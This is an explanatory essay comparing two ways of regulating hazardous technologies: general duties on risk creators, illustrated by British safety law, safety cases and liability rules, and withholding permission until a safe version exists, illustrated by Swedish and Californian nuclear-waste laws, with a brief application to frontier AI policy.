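# Regulating Hazardous Technologies: Duties on Everyone Who Creates a Risk, or a Safe Version First

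## Two ways to regulate a dangerous technology

States regulate hazardous technologies through permits, safety standards and rules about who pays for accidents. These rules usually reflect a choice about when to allow the technology. Suppose a state has several finished nuclear reactors waiting to start, but no way to dispose of the waste they will produce. It can license each operator under strict duties to keep the spent fuel cool and contained, monitor it, and take responsibility for any leak. Or it can refuse to license any of them until someone has shown how to dispose of the waste permanently.

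Both choices have drawbacks. If the state licenses the reactors, it gets electricity but also a growing stock of waste that nobody may ever find a way to dispose of permanently. If it refuses, it avoids new waste, but expensive plants stand idle until the research is finished, and other power stations with their own hazards supply the electricity instead. Sweden chose to refuse in 1977. According to *Model or Muddle?*, a history of Swedish waste policy, the third reactor at the Ringhals plant was awaiting its operating licence at the time.

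The same choice comes up for power-plant emissions, cars, industrial chemicals and genetic engineering. People now argue about it for artificial intelligence too, often without saying which approach they mean.

### Hazard, risk and who answers for them

Regulators tend to distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which mean much the same in everyday speech. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes decisions, gives a standard version of the distinction. A hazard is a thing's potential to cause harm because of what it is, and a risk is the chance that the hazard will hurt someone, or something people value, in some specified way. Spent nuclear fuel is a hazard wherever it lies, but the risk depends on whether it is in an open pool beside a town or in a sealed canister deep in rock.

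HSE gives the example of a flammable substance in a store. The owner can do without the substance, keep less of it, switch to a safer one, or store it better. Doing without it removes the hazard, while storing it better lowers the risk but leaves the hazard in place. Likewise, a "safe version" of a technology is a design or added component that delivers the benefit with the main hazard either removed or reduced to a level that society accepts.

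A risk creator is a person or organisation whose activity exposes others to possible harm. A duty holder is a risk creator whom the law requires to control the risk. HSE's *Strategy, policy and legal framework* says that those who create risks have a responsibility to manage them. In practice, HSE expects duty holders to deal only with hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, because a duty to address every conceivable hazard would create too much useless work. This limit is sensible for a warehouse but harder to apply to a new technology, where people may disagree about what is foreseeable.

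The main reason to impose duties is external cost, the part of an activity's cost that falls on people other than whoever runs it. For example, a precaution might cost an operator $1 million and cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%. It would prevent $2 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But if all of the harm would fall on the neighbours, the operator has no financial reason to buy it.

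The state can correct this before any harm happens, with permits and standards that require the precaution. Or it can use liability, which makes the operator pay for harm afterwards. If the operator expects to pay the full $100 million, the $2 million saving goes to the operator, so it buys the precaution without an inspector telling it to.

Economists who study law have long examined the choice between the two. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, reduced it to four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Ability to pay matters a great deal for dangerous technologies. If the operator in the example had only $20 million in assets, the precaution would save it just $400,000 on average, so it wouldn't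 spend $1 million on it. Regulators, however, don't know exactly how risky each activity is. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, modeled both problems together and concluded that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone.

Economists had mostly treated liability after harm and safety regulation beforehand as substitutes. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that under uncertainty, liability for carelessness leads to inefficient outcomes on its own, and that regulation beforehand can correct them.

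A system of duties can use both. The refusal of a permit, by its nature, works only beforehand.

### Three questions that separate the approaches

A safe-version condition is a legal rule that withholds permission for an activity until someone has shown that a safe version exists. Three questions distinguish it from a system of duties on everyone who creates the risk.

| | Duties on everyone who creates the risk | Safe-version condition |
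|---|---|---|
| May the activity go on meanwhile? | Yes, for every duty holder that meets its duties | No, for anyone the rule covers |
| Who must prove what? | Each duty holder, that it has assessed and controlled the risks of its own operation | Whoever wants permission, that a safe version or the missing safety component exists |
| Who has to develop the safe version? | Nobody in particular | Nobody by direct order, but no permission comes until someone does |

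Actual law doesn't separate the two approaches so neatly. In the British system, a duty holder must carry out a proper risk assessment, put controls in place that at least match good practice, and keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further step would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit (the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, or ALARP). But HSE also holds that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits, and it would rule out an activity that creates them unless the activity can be modified to bring the risk down enough. For those risks, the system of duties works much like a requirement to have a safe version first.

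Much of the difficulty comes from the word "shown", which could mean a working example, a prototype, or only a convincing plan. Under the Swedish law, as translated in KBS's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979), owners had to demonstrate "how and where" "absolutely safe" final storage could be achieved. That standard is about as demanding as one can be, yet nobody had to dig a repository before starting a reactor. Two similarly worded conditions could therefore delay a technology for very different lengths of time, depending on what the authorities accept as evidence.

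The question of who develops the safe version seems to get less attention than it deserves. In Sweden, the firms that wanted permission could work on the problem themselves, and the country's four nuclear utilities set up a joint project, KBS, to meet the law's demand. California's comparable law, the subject of the U.S. Supreme Court's *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), barred new reactors until there was a proven disposal technology. According to the legal summary *Preemption*, the state was itself waiting for the federal government to develop a disposal strategy. A condition gives the applicant a strong motive to solve the problem, but that motive does little if someone else has to develop the solution.

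Under a system of duties, the motive to find a safer design is weaker from the start, because an operator that meets its duties may run the old design for decades. If the duties are expensive enough, a safer design will pay for itself, but the law doesn't depend on anyone finding one.

### What a safe-version condition is not

A permanent ban stops the activity whatever the evidence, whereas a safe-version condition stops it only until someone produces evidence specified in advance. If nobody could ever meet the condition, it amounts to a permanent ban, and people who want a technology gone have an obvious reason to write such a condition.

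Product-by-product approval is easier to confuse with a safe-version condition, because it also requires the maker to prove safety before selling anything. Medicines are the familiar example. The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* notes that companies once sold drugs with no testing or quality control, and that testing before sale became normal only as people demanded more care up front, especially in the 20th century. But when a drug fails its trial, its maker can't sell it, while other companies can go on selling theirs. A safe-version condition concerns a hazard that the whole technology shares, so every applicant has to wait until the same problem is solved, and they can work on one solution together, as the Swedish utilities did.

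Voluntary research into safer designs may well produce the same invention as a condition would. But no permission depends on the result, so a firm that finds the dangerous version cheaper can legally keep using it.

Some rules fall between the two approaches. Staged permission lets a developer build or test on incomplete evidence but requires full proof of safety before operation. A technology-forcing standard lets the activity continue but sets a deadline for meeting a limit that no design on the market can yet achieve.

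### What "build it safely first" can mean for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the term by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, and predicts that the boundary will move as the technology does. That is reasonable as a description, but a law would need a firmer definition because a company must be able to tell whether it is a duty holder.

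An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. An aligned system is the nearest thing in this field to a "safe version", but the match is loose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A model that faithfully does what its user wants can still be dangerous if the user wants a weapon. The report also notes that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks, which makes the rest an external cost in the sense above.

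A call for developers to build AI safely first may be a proposal for a condition on everyone. The clearest example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and which has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described this as a ban until the technology can be deployed safely, which leaves out public buy-in. That requirement matters for the comparison with Sweden because public consent isn't a safety test. An applicant also can't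 produce a scientific consensus by its own efforts, though it can do research and present a design. The prohibition would also begin at development, whereas the Swedish law stopped owners from loading fuel into reactors.

"A safe version first" can also describe one developer's plan to build the technology before anyone less careful does. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a commentary on the AI industry, suggests, explicitly as speculation, that DeepMind, now owned by Google, once hoped to gather all the talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, so that they could check their work at leisure instead of racing. Such a plan binds only the developer that adopts it. In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight gives the basic objection as a story in which one person solves the very hard problem of building a harmless AI, then a second, sloppy person sees how good it is and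 builds another. Rules on who may build AI, or limits on access to the hardware, might prevent this, but dynomight thinks these are largely separate from the technical problem of alignment, and perhaps harder.

Finally, "safe first" can be a research priority, a view about where money and talent should go. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out such an agenda. The contributors present it as a scientific consensus on technical research and say it is not a policy document, so it doesn't require developers to wait for the results or prove anything in the meantime. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them and more accountability when they don't.

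## Duties on everyone who creates the risk

Britain's workplace safety law is probably the clearest example of a system that makes whoever creates a risk responsible for controlling it. The law grew out of a 1972 report by a committee under Lord Robens, a former Labour minister. At the time, about 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain and about half a million were being injured. People still cite the report well outside the field of workplace safety. The Australian lawyer John Payne (2018), in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, sent the full text to a Queensland parliamentary inquiry into the underpayment of wages.

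### The Robens report and the 1974 Act

The Robens committee thought Britain had too much safety law. Nine groups of statutes contained or supported nearly 500 sets of detailed rules, including rules from 1903 on cutting files by hand. Yet no safety statute covered the workplaces of about five million people. Adding more rules seemed unlikely to help. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents, but could trace only 50 to a clear breach of the regulations. Most of the others came from working habits, untidy sites and human error, which are hard to regulate.

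The committee concluded that the main responsibility for reducing accidents lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". The state would provide a framework of law and inspection, and firms would work out for themselves how to run a safe workplace.

Many witnesses had asked for much wider licensing instead, and the committee mostly turned them down. It thought licence conditions were of little use when they had to fit very different workplaces, and that licensing took up a lot of staff. It also worried that firms would come to see safety as the licensing authority's job. But it wanted the state to keep licensing high-hazard installations, such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals. So even the committee whose report did most to establish general duties in Britain didn't rely on them alone where one failure could kill many people.

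Parliament turned most of this into law two years later. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, every employer must ensure the health and safety of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers owe a similar duty to anyone else their work may affect, and whoever controls premises owes one to other people who come there to work or use equipment. A case the committee had come across shows why these wider duties mattered. After a factory inspector pointed out a defective spin-dryer in a laundry, the owner moved it to his self-service launderette, which the law then did not cover because it had no employees. The machine went on to seriously injure two children.

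The duties cover almost everyone, but since 2015 self-employed people have owed the duty to others only if regulations list their kind of work.

The Act also makes prosecution fairly easy. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Defence of reasonable practicability*, a note on a case under the Act, prosecutors need to prove only that a risk of injury existed, without identifying what the employer did wrong. Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), the accused must then prove that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable. A safe-version condition also puts the burden of proof on the risk creator, but under the Act most employers have to prove their case only if someone prosecutes them, when the activity may have been running for years.

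Inspectors can also act before anyone gets hurt. The committee proposed letting them order an employer to fix a fault by a deadline, or to stop work at once if the danger was imminent. Such an order applies to one machine or site, so other firms can go on using the same technology.

*Reflections on Robens*, by four retired HSE officials (Ashton, Eves and colleagues), notes that the Robens approach still has admirers who credit it with transforming safety and critics who call it naive. The criticism is understandable, because the committee blamed accidents mainly on apathy, while an employer may skip a precaution deliberately to save money. Deaths at work have fallen a great deal since 1974, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because Britain has also lost most of its mines and much of its heavy industry. The rate of fatal accidents in factories had also already dropped from 17.5 per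 100,000 workers a year in the 1900s to 4.5 in the 1960s, under the old law that the committee wanted to replace.

### How much safety is enough

Much of this system depends on the meaning of "reasonably practicable". A duty holder may stop adding precautions only when the money, time and trouble a further one would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. This rule comes from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The rule deliberately favours safety, since a precaution is still compulsory when its burden somewhat outweighs its benefit.

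How the test applies depends on the level of risk. HSE treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, who haven't chosen to run it. Below about 1 in a million, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable and doesn't usually press for further action. Between those limits, a risk is tolerable only if the duty holder has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE first set out this scheme for nuclear power stations and later extended it to other industries. As a rule of thumb, it also treats the risk of an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

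Suppose each of 50 workers at a plant faces a yearly risk of death of 5 in 10,000, which is in the middle range. A new safety measure would cost £2 million and cut each worker's yearly risk by 1 in 10,000 for 40 years. It would prevent 0.2 expected deaths (50 × 1/10,000 × 40). If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £0.4 million, a fifth of the cost.

The current official value is a little higher. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the total cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters of that is the human cost, and the rest includes lost output, healthcare and legal expenses. At that value, the benefit is about £453,000, and the cost is 4.4 times as large.

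Whether 4.4 is "gross" disproportion is a matter of judgment. HSE has no formula and says the courts haven't given authoritative guidance on which factors to consider. Its nuclear inspectors start from factors that HSE put to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987. The table applies them to the same measure, assuming in two rows that the 50 people are neighbours of the plant.

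| Who faces the risk | Starting factor | Most the duty holder would have to spend | Is the £2 million measure compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, low risk | 2 | £0.9 million | No |
| Workers | Up to 3 | £1.4 million | No |
| Members of the public, high risk | 10 | £4.5 million | Yes |

The result depends on the inputs as much as on the factor. If the measure really cuts each worker's risk by 2 in 10,000, the cost is only 2.2 times the benefit, and the employer would probably have to pay for it. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. This measure fails the test by a factor of only about 1.5, and when a measure fails by less than a factor of three, HSE doesn't consider the calculation compelling unless the duty holder chose its inputs cautiously.

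Timing has the opposite effect, because most of the avoided deaths would have occurred years in the future. *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising its own spending, discounts effects on life and health by 1.5% a year. If the employer pays the £2 million at the start, discounting at that rate reduces the benefit to about £340,000 and raises the ratio of cost to benefit to nearly six.

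Most employers follow established good practice instead of doing this calculation, and HSE doesn't let them use a cost-benefit calculation to justify doing less. The calculation matters more for large or unusual plants, where nobody has yet agreed what good practice is.

### Safety cases and Piper Alpha

For some of those plants, Britain requires the operator to prepare a safety case in advance. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear industry and large chemical sites already had versions of it when the Piper Alpha disaster led Britain to require it for offshore oil and gas.

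Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental Petroleum, exploded and burned on July 6, 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the disaster most likely began when a pump failed that evening and the night shift tried to start another whose safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Workers had put a metal plate over the opening, and the night shift was apparently unaware that the valve was missing. Gas condensate leaked past the plate and ignited, and pipelines from neighbouring platforms later ruptured and fed the fire.

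Under Occidental's written permit system, the night shift should have learned about the valve, but Cullen found that staff habitually ignored the procedure. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and hadn't noticed this. Cullen concluded that more inspection against detailed rules wouldn't be enough, and that operators should have to demonstrate that they understood and controlled their own hazards. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. It also moved offshore safety to HSE from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting oil production.

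The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. Each operator had to write a safety case that identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and showed that the operator had reduced them as low as reasonably practicable. It also had to show that its management system was adequate and would be audited. No installation could operate unless HSE had accepted its safety case. This is a form of permission, but each operator needed it only for its own platform. Existing platforms also kept producing while their operators wrote their safety cases, and the operators had until November 1995 to get them accepted. Under a safe-version condition, those platforms would have shut down until HSE accepted their cases.

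It is hard to tell how much the safety cases achieved, because they arrived together with a new regulator and new rules on fire and evacuation, and the disaster had badly shaken the industry. *Deep Water* (2011), the U.S. commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, compared death rates among offshore workers between 2004 and 2009. Per hour worked, the rate in American waters was more than four times that in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain and Norway had moved away from detailed rules by then, while the United States still relied on them. The gap is consistent with the European approach being better, but the two regions also differ in many other ways.

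HSE's own inspections between 2004 and 2007 produced less favourable results. HSE examined how operators maintained safety-critical equipment on nearly 100 offshore installations, all of which needed accepted safety cases. Maintenance varied widely, even between installations run by the same company, and it thought that senior managers often didn't know enough about the state of their equipment. An operator can evidently have an accepted safety case and still fail to maintain its equipment properly.

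The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 is the standard example of a safety case becoming paperwork. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that BAE Systems, the contractor, had left around 40% of the identified hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years, and treated the document as a formality. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have caught the fire hazard and prevented the crash. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them much shorter and have them written by the people who operate the equipment.

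Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer, raised a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work better than the alternatives. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Her objection seems to deserve serious weight, since a regulator usually knows less about the system than the operator and sees mainly the evidence the operator has chosen. A safety case is probably most useful where the regulator has the staff and expertise to reject it.

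### Making risk creators pay for harm

A duty can also take effect after the harm, through the courts. Negligence law requires victims to show that whoever harmed them was careless, while strict liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it even if they were careful. English law has had a version of strict liability since *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner had to compensate a neighbour after water from his reservoir flooded the neighbour's coal mine, although he hadn't personally been careless. American courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting.

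The two rules can lead to the same precautions and still have different effects. The operator in the earlier example can spend $1 million to cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%. It will do so under either rule, as long as it could pay the damages. But a 1% chance remains, which is an expected loss of $1 million. Under negligence law the neighbours bear that loss, because the operator has been careful enough. Under strict liability the operator bears it, so it will run the plant only if the plant earns enough to cover the remaining expected loss as well as the precaution. Strict liability therefore discourages activities that aren't worth their risk even when people carry them out carefully.

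Of Shavell's four factors for choosing between liability and regulation, two usually favour liability and two favour regulation. Private parties usually know more about their own activities than an official does, and liability leaves the choice of precautions to them. Liability also tends to cost less to run, since courts deal only with accidents that happen, whereas inspectors must also check firms that would never have caused one. But liability does little to deter a firm that couldn't pay for the harm or that nobody would sue. Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes decades to appear, or can't be traced to one source.

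Liability suits a case like a badly stacked shelf falling on a customer, because the shop knows how it stacks its shelves, the injury is obvious, and the shop can pay. It suits air pollution that causes cancer 30 years later poorly, because nearly the opposite is true there. Shavell thought that, broadly speaking, societies already divide risks sensibly between liability and regulation.

### When the damage exceeds what a firm can pay

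To keep liability working, a state may have to cap it and contribute public money, as the United States did for nuclear power. In the 1950s American insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, and companies were unwilling to build reactors that could bankrupt them. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of public money to the private insurance and capped liability for an accident at the total, $560 million. That was less than a tenth of the property damage in the study's worst case.

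Congress later replaced the public money with contributions from the industry. Each large nuclear plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator of a large reactor in the country has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. This brings the total to about $16 billion, which is the limit on liability.

The shared pool gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety, since they would all pay if the least safe one had an accident. Another serious accident could also turn the public against every reactor. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the industry set up its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and used peer pressure to raise standards.

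But $16 billion is small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster, including compensation, decontamination and dismantling the reactors, at 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $190 billion at the time. Japan has no cap on an operator's liability, but the plant's owner couldn't pay and survived only because the state lent it enormous sums. Because a company can't pay more than it has, removing the American cap would not do much by itself to protect victims.

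The cap also works as a subsidy, since operators don't have to insure against the largest accidents. Economists disagree widely about the size of the subsidy. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) put it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules Congress adopted in 1988, while the Congressional Budget Office (2008) put it at about $600,000. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how likely a very rare accident is and how much damage it would do, which a regulator would also want to know.

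The United States also licenses reactors, including their construction and operation, so it doesn't rely on liability alone to keep them safe.

### Charging for each unit of harm

A carbon price avoids several of these difficulties. Everyone it covers pays for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, either through a tax or by buying an allowance. Nobody has to prove who caused a particular flood, and emitters pay when they emit, so it matters much less whether they could afford the eventual damage. A power company can keep burning coal if it pays, but a higher price makes cleaner plants more attractive. This works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm to the climate wherever it comes from, and because regulators can calculate emissions quite accurately from the fuel a plant burns. Few other hazards are so easy to price. Regulators can't measure the chance of a reactor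 accident as accurately, for example.

### What duties on risk creators presuppose

All of these tools depend on somebody knowing about the hazard. Employers can't assess a danger that nobody has recognised, and HSE expects them to deal only with reasonably foreseeable ones. The Robens committee was worried about this in 1972. Industry was introducing new chemicals quickly, and some diseases appeared only long after workers had breathed in the cause. Asbestosis, one such disease, killed 112 people in Britain in 1968.

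The risk also has to be measurable, at least roughly. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. If the chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to spend about £93,000. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, the figure would be about £9.3 million. Experience at the plant would be little help in telling which chance was right, because even at the higher rate the plant would have about a 97.5% chance of running for all 25 years without an explosion. The company would have to rely on data from similar plants or on an analysis of how the parts could fail.

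It must also be possible to identify who creates the risk. This is easy with one employer and one machine, but harder when several firms gradually build hazardous plants next to each other, a problem the Robens committee noticed around some British industrial sites. Each firm may control its own risk well enough while the neighbourhood becomes steadily more dangerous.

Finally, people have to be able to survive the harm and learn from it. The committee observed that much of Britain's safety law had followed disasters that nobody foresaw, and Piper Alpha later fitted the same pattern. Terrible as it was, it left a court to hold the inquiry, an industry to reform, and other platforms whose operators could use the lessons. Liability likewise needs victims who can sue and a defendant who can still pay them. An irreversible harm, which nobody can repair or compensate and which leaves no chance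 to try again, removes most of these conditions.

HSE partly allows for the problem by expecting stricter measures when a risk is more uncertain, especially if the harm would be irreversible or would fall on future generations. It may also give more weight to how bad the outcome would be than to how likely it is.

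## Permission withheld until a safe version exists

When nobody can estimate a risk well, or the harm would be irreversible, a state may prefer to withhold permission until someone has dealt with the hazard. Sweden and California both did this with nuclear waste in the 1970s, and American biologists did something similar with genetic engineering. The biologists had their safe version in about two years. Sweden gave its idle reactors permission to start about three years after parliament passed the law. California has waited fifty years and still doesn't allow new reactors.

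### Sweden's Stipulation Act

Thorbjörn Fälldin became Sweden's prime minister in 1976 after campaigning to close every reactor in the country by 1985. Sundqvist (2002), in *Interpreting Absolute Safety*, describes stopping nuclear power as Fälldin's first priority in office, and new legislation on nuclear waste as one of his most important tools. But his Centre Party governed with two parties that were friendlier to nuclear power, so he couldn't just ban it. All three parties could vote for the Stipulation Act of April 1977, because opponents of nuclear power could hope that nobody would meet its condition, while supporters could expect the industry to meet it.

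The Act gave owners two ways to get permission to load a new reactor with fuel. An owner could produce a contract for reprocessing, which separates reusable uranium and plutonium from the spent fuel, and show how and where it could dispose of the remaining high-level waste. Or it could show how and where to store the spent fuel itself. According to the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *Nuclear Waste State-of-the-Art Report 2017* (2017), the owner had to provide more than general plans and sketches, specifying the form of the waste, the layout of the site and the means of transporting the fuel. The assessment also had to cover leaks caused by natural processes, accidents or war. But the owner didn't need to have a site ready.

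The Act exempted the five reactors that were already running. The government set separate terms for a sixth, Barsebäck 2. Fälldin had promised shortly before the election that it would never start, but his government let it start as long as its owner produced a reprocessing contract by October 1977, with no requirement for final storage. His opponents accused him of breaking his word. These exceptions are hard to justify on safety grounds, since waste from an old reactor is just as dangerous as waste from a new one. They make more sense as a way to avoid closing plants that people already relied on for electricity.

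The four utilities responded by setting up KBS in December 1976, before parliament had passed the law, and KBS published its first report a year later. It proposed to send the spent fuel abroad for reprocessing and take back the waste as glass, sealed in steel cylinders. Thirteen reactors running for 30 years would produce about 9,000 cylinders. These would cool for 30 years, which would roughly halve the heat they gave off. They would then go into lead and titanium canisters in tunnels 500 metres down in the bedrock, and workers would eventually fill the tunnels with sand and clay to keep water out. KBS assumed that the canisters would stay intact for only 1,000 years, though it expected them to last longer. A second report, in June 1978, covered spent fuel that had not been reprocessed.

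Showing where the waste could be buried was harder than showing how. KBS drilled to about 500 metres at three sites to establish that Sweden had suitable rock, but it wasn't proposing to build at any of them. The government sent the plan to reviewers in Sweden and abroad, who disagreed about the geology and about what "absolutely safe" meant. *Nuclear politics in Sweden*, an article from the time, criticised the plan for relying on uncertain data. In October 1978 the government refused permission for the first two reactors. It accepted KBS's methods, but held that the owners hadn't shown that a large enough formation of suitable rock was available.

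The coalition broke up over nuclear power that week. KBS drilled more holes, including at Sternö on the south coast. In March 1979 the nuclear inspectorate accepted the results, although most of the geologists advising it had doubts. The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania happened the same month, and Sweden's politicians decided to hold a referendum. In March 1980, 58% of voters chose one of the two options that let Sweden run twelve reactors before eventually phasing them out. The government approved all four pending applications soon afterwards. Sundqvist points out that the referendum was, in effect, a vote on whether the bedrock was safe enough, though he doubts most voters realised this.

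By then Ringhals 3 had stood finished for more than three years, and Sweden had completed three more reactors that it couldn't use. The delay was expensive, and a vote decided the matter more than the geology did. Still, the Act pushed the industry to produce a detailed disposal plan within a year. As far as the Council could tell, the people who first developed Swedish nuclear power hadn't considered final disposal, and in the 1950s and 1960s some radioactive waste went into the sea.

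The Nuclear Activities Act replaced the Stipulation Act in 1984. To start a new reactor, the owner now had to show a disposal method acceptable in terms of safety and radiation protection, a much more ordinary standard than absolute safety. The last two of the twelve reactors were allowed to load fuel on the basis of KBS-3, a 1983 design that puts spent fuel in copper canisters surrounded by clay.

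The more lasting change was in the owners' duties. Under the 1984 Act and a financing law from 1981, reactor owners must dispose of their own waste, pay for its disposal and carry out the necessary research. They submit a joint research programme to the government every three years, and they keep these duties even if they lose their licences or shut their reactors. Sweden had largely moved from requiring a safe version first to placing duties on those who create the risk. Unlike the British duties described earlier, the Swedish ones oblige specific parties, the reactor owners, to develop a safe version.

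SKB, the waste company that the utilities own, applied in 2011 to build a KBS-3 repository at Forsmark, on the coast north of Stockholm. The government granted a licence in January 2022. As of April 2024, SKB still needed the environmental court to set conditions and the radiation safety authority to approve a preliminary safety report, according to *Sweden's Eighth National Report under the Joint Convention* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2024). The court issued its permit that October, and SKB started work at the site in January 2025. It expects to bury the first canisters in the 2030s, almost sixty years after parliament passed the Stipulation Act. All five reactors that the Act exempted have already closed.

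### California's fifty-year wait

California's legislature passed its condition on new reactors in June 1976, days before the state voted on Proposition 15, a ballot measure that could have closed existing reactors as well. Voters rejected the measure by about two to one, but the milder law stayed in force. It bars new reactors until the California Energy Commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of high-level waste exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it (LegalFix, *Section 25524.2*). A companion section sets a similar condition for reprocessing.

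Like Sweden, California exempted existing plants, but it defined "existing" more broadly. The law exempts the two reactors at Diablo Canyon, which didn't begin commercial operation until 1985 and 1986. Under the companion section, in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Resources Code*, other developers can't start installing permanent structures until they meet its requirements. As a result, California never had several finished reactors standing idle, and refusing permission cost it much less than it cost Sweden.

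In 2013 campaigners proposed a ballot measure that would have shut the Diablo Canyon plant, which was already running, until California's two conditions were met. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2013) warned that a court might then order compensation for the owner, possibly more than $2 billion.

The argument over what "demonstrated" meant started almost at once. In hearings before the Energy Commission in 1977, the nuclear industry proposed that a technology should count as demonstrated once engineers knew enough to design and build a full-scale plant, even if nobody had ever operated one. John Rae, a historian of technology, supported this view with historical examples in *"Demonstrated" Technology*. James Watt's steam engine of 1769 never went into commercial use, but it showed that his design worked. Douglas Aircraft built only one DC-1, which was enough to prove the design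 behind the very successful DC-3. Rae concluded that, by the same standard, the United States already had a demonstrated technology for managing high-level waste.

His examples are probably too favorable to nuclear waste. Watt could test his engine by running it, but a repository has to contain its waste for something like 100,000 years. A prototype can show that engineers know how to dig the tunnels, weld the canisters and put them in place, but not that the canisters will last that long. For that, engineers have to rely on laboratory tests, evidence from old rocks, and calculation. In 1977, federal auditors at the GAO also listed a lack of demonstrated disposal technologies among the country's waste problems.

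In January 1978 the Energy Commission decided it couldn't make the required findings. Legislators refused to exempt Sundesert, a plant that San Diego's electric utility had planned in the desert near the Arizona border, and the utility then abandoned it later that year.

Pacific Gas and Electric, which owned Diablo Canyon, challenged the law. Federal law leaves the radiation safety of reactors to the federal government, so a state can't ban reactors on safety grounds. A district court struck down the disposal condition for that reason, and an appeals court restored it. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld it because it accepted that California's purpose was economic. If the country had nowhere to put the waste, storage pools might fill up and force reactors to close, which made nuclear electricity an uncertain investment.

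Legally, then, California's condition isn't a safety rule. An identical ban with a preamble about radioactive leaks would presumably have failed, so the outcome seems to have depended heavily on how the state described its purpose. Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983) reports that the ruling surprised many observers.

### Licensing reactors without a solution

The federal government had already faced the same choice and decided the other way. In 1976 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop licensing reactors until it had determined that their waste could be permanently disposed of safely. The NRC refused. It said it was reasonably confident that a safe solution would be found in due course, and that it wouldn't go on licensing reactors otherwise. In *NRDC v. NRC* (1978) a federal appeals court upheld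 the refusal. Congress had known about the waste problem for years and had let licensing continue, so the judges saw no sign that Congress wanted the NRC to wait. In 1961 the Supreme Court had similarly let construction of the Fermi reactor near Detroit go ahead while its safety was still unsettled.

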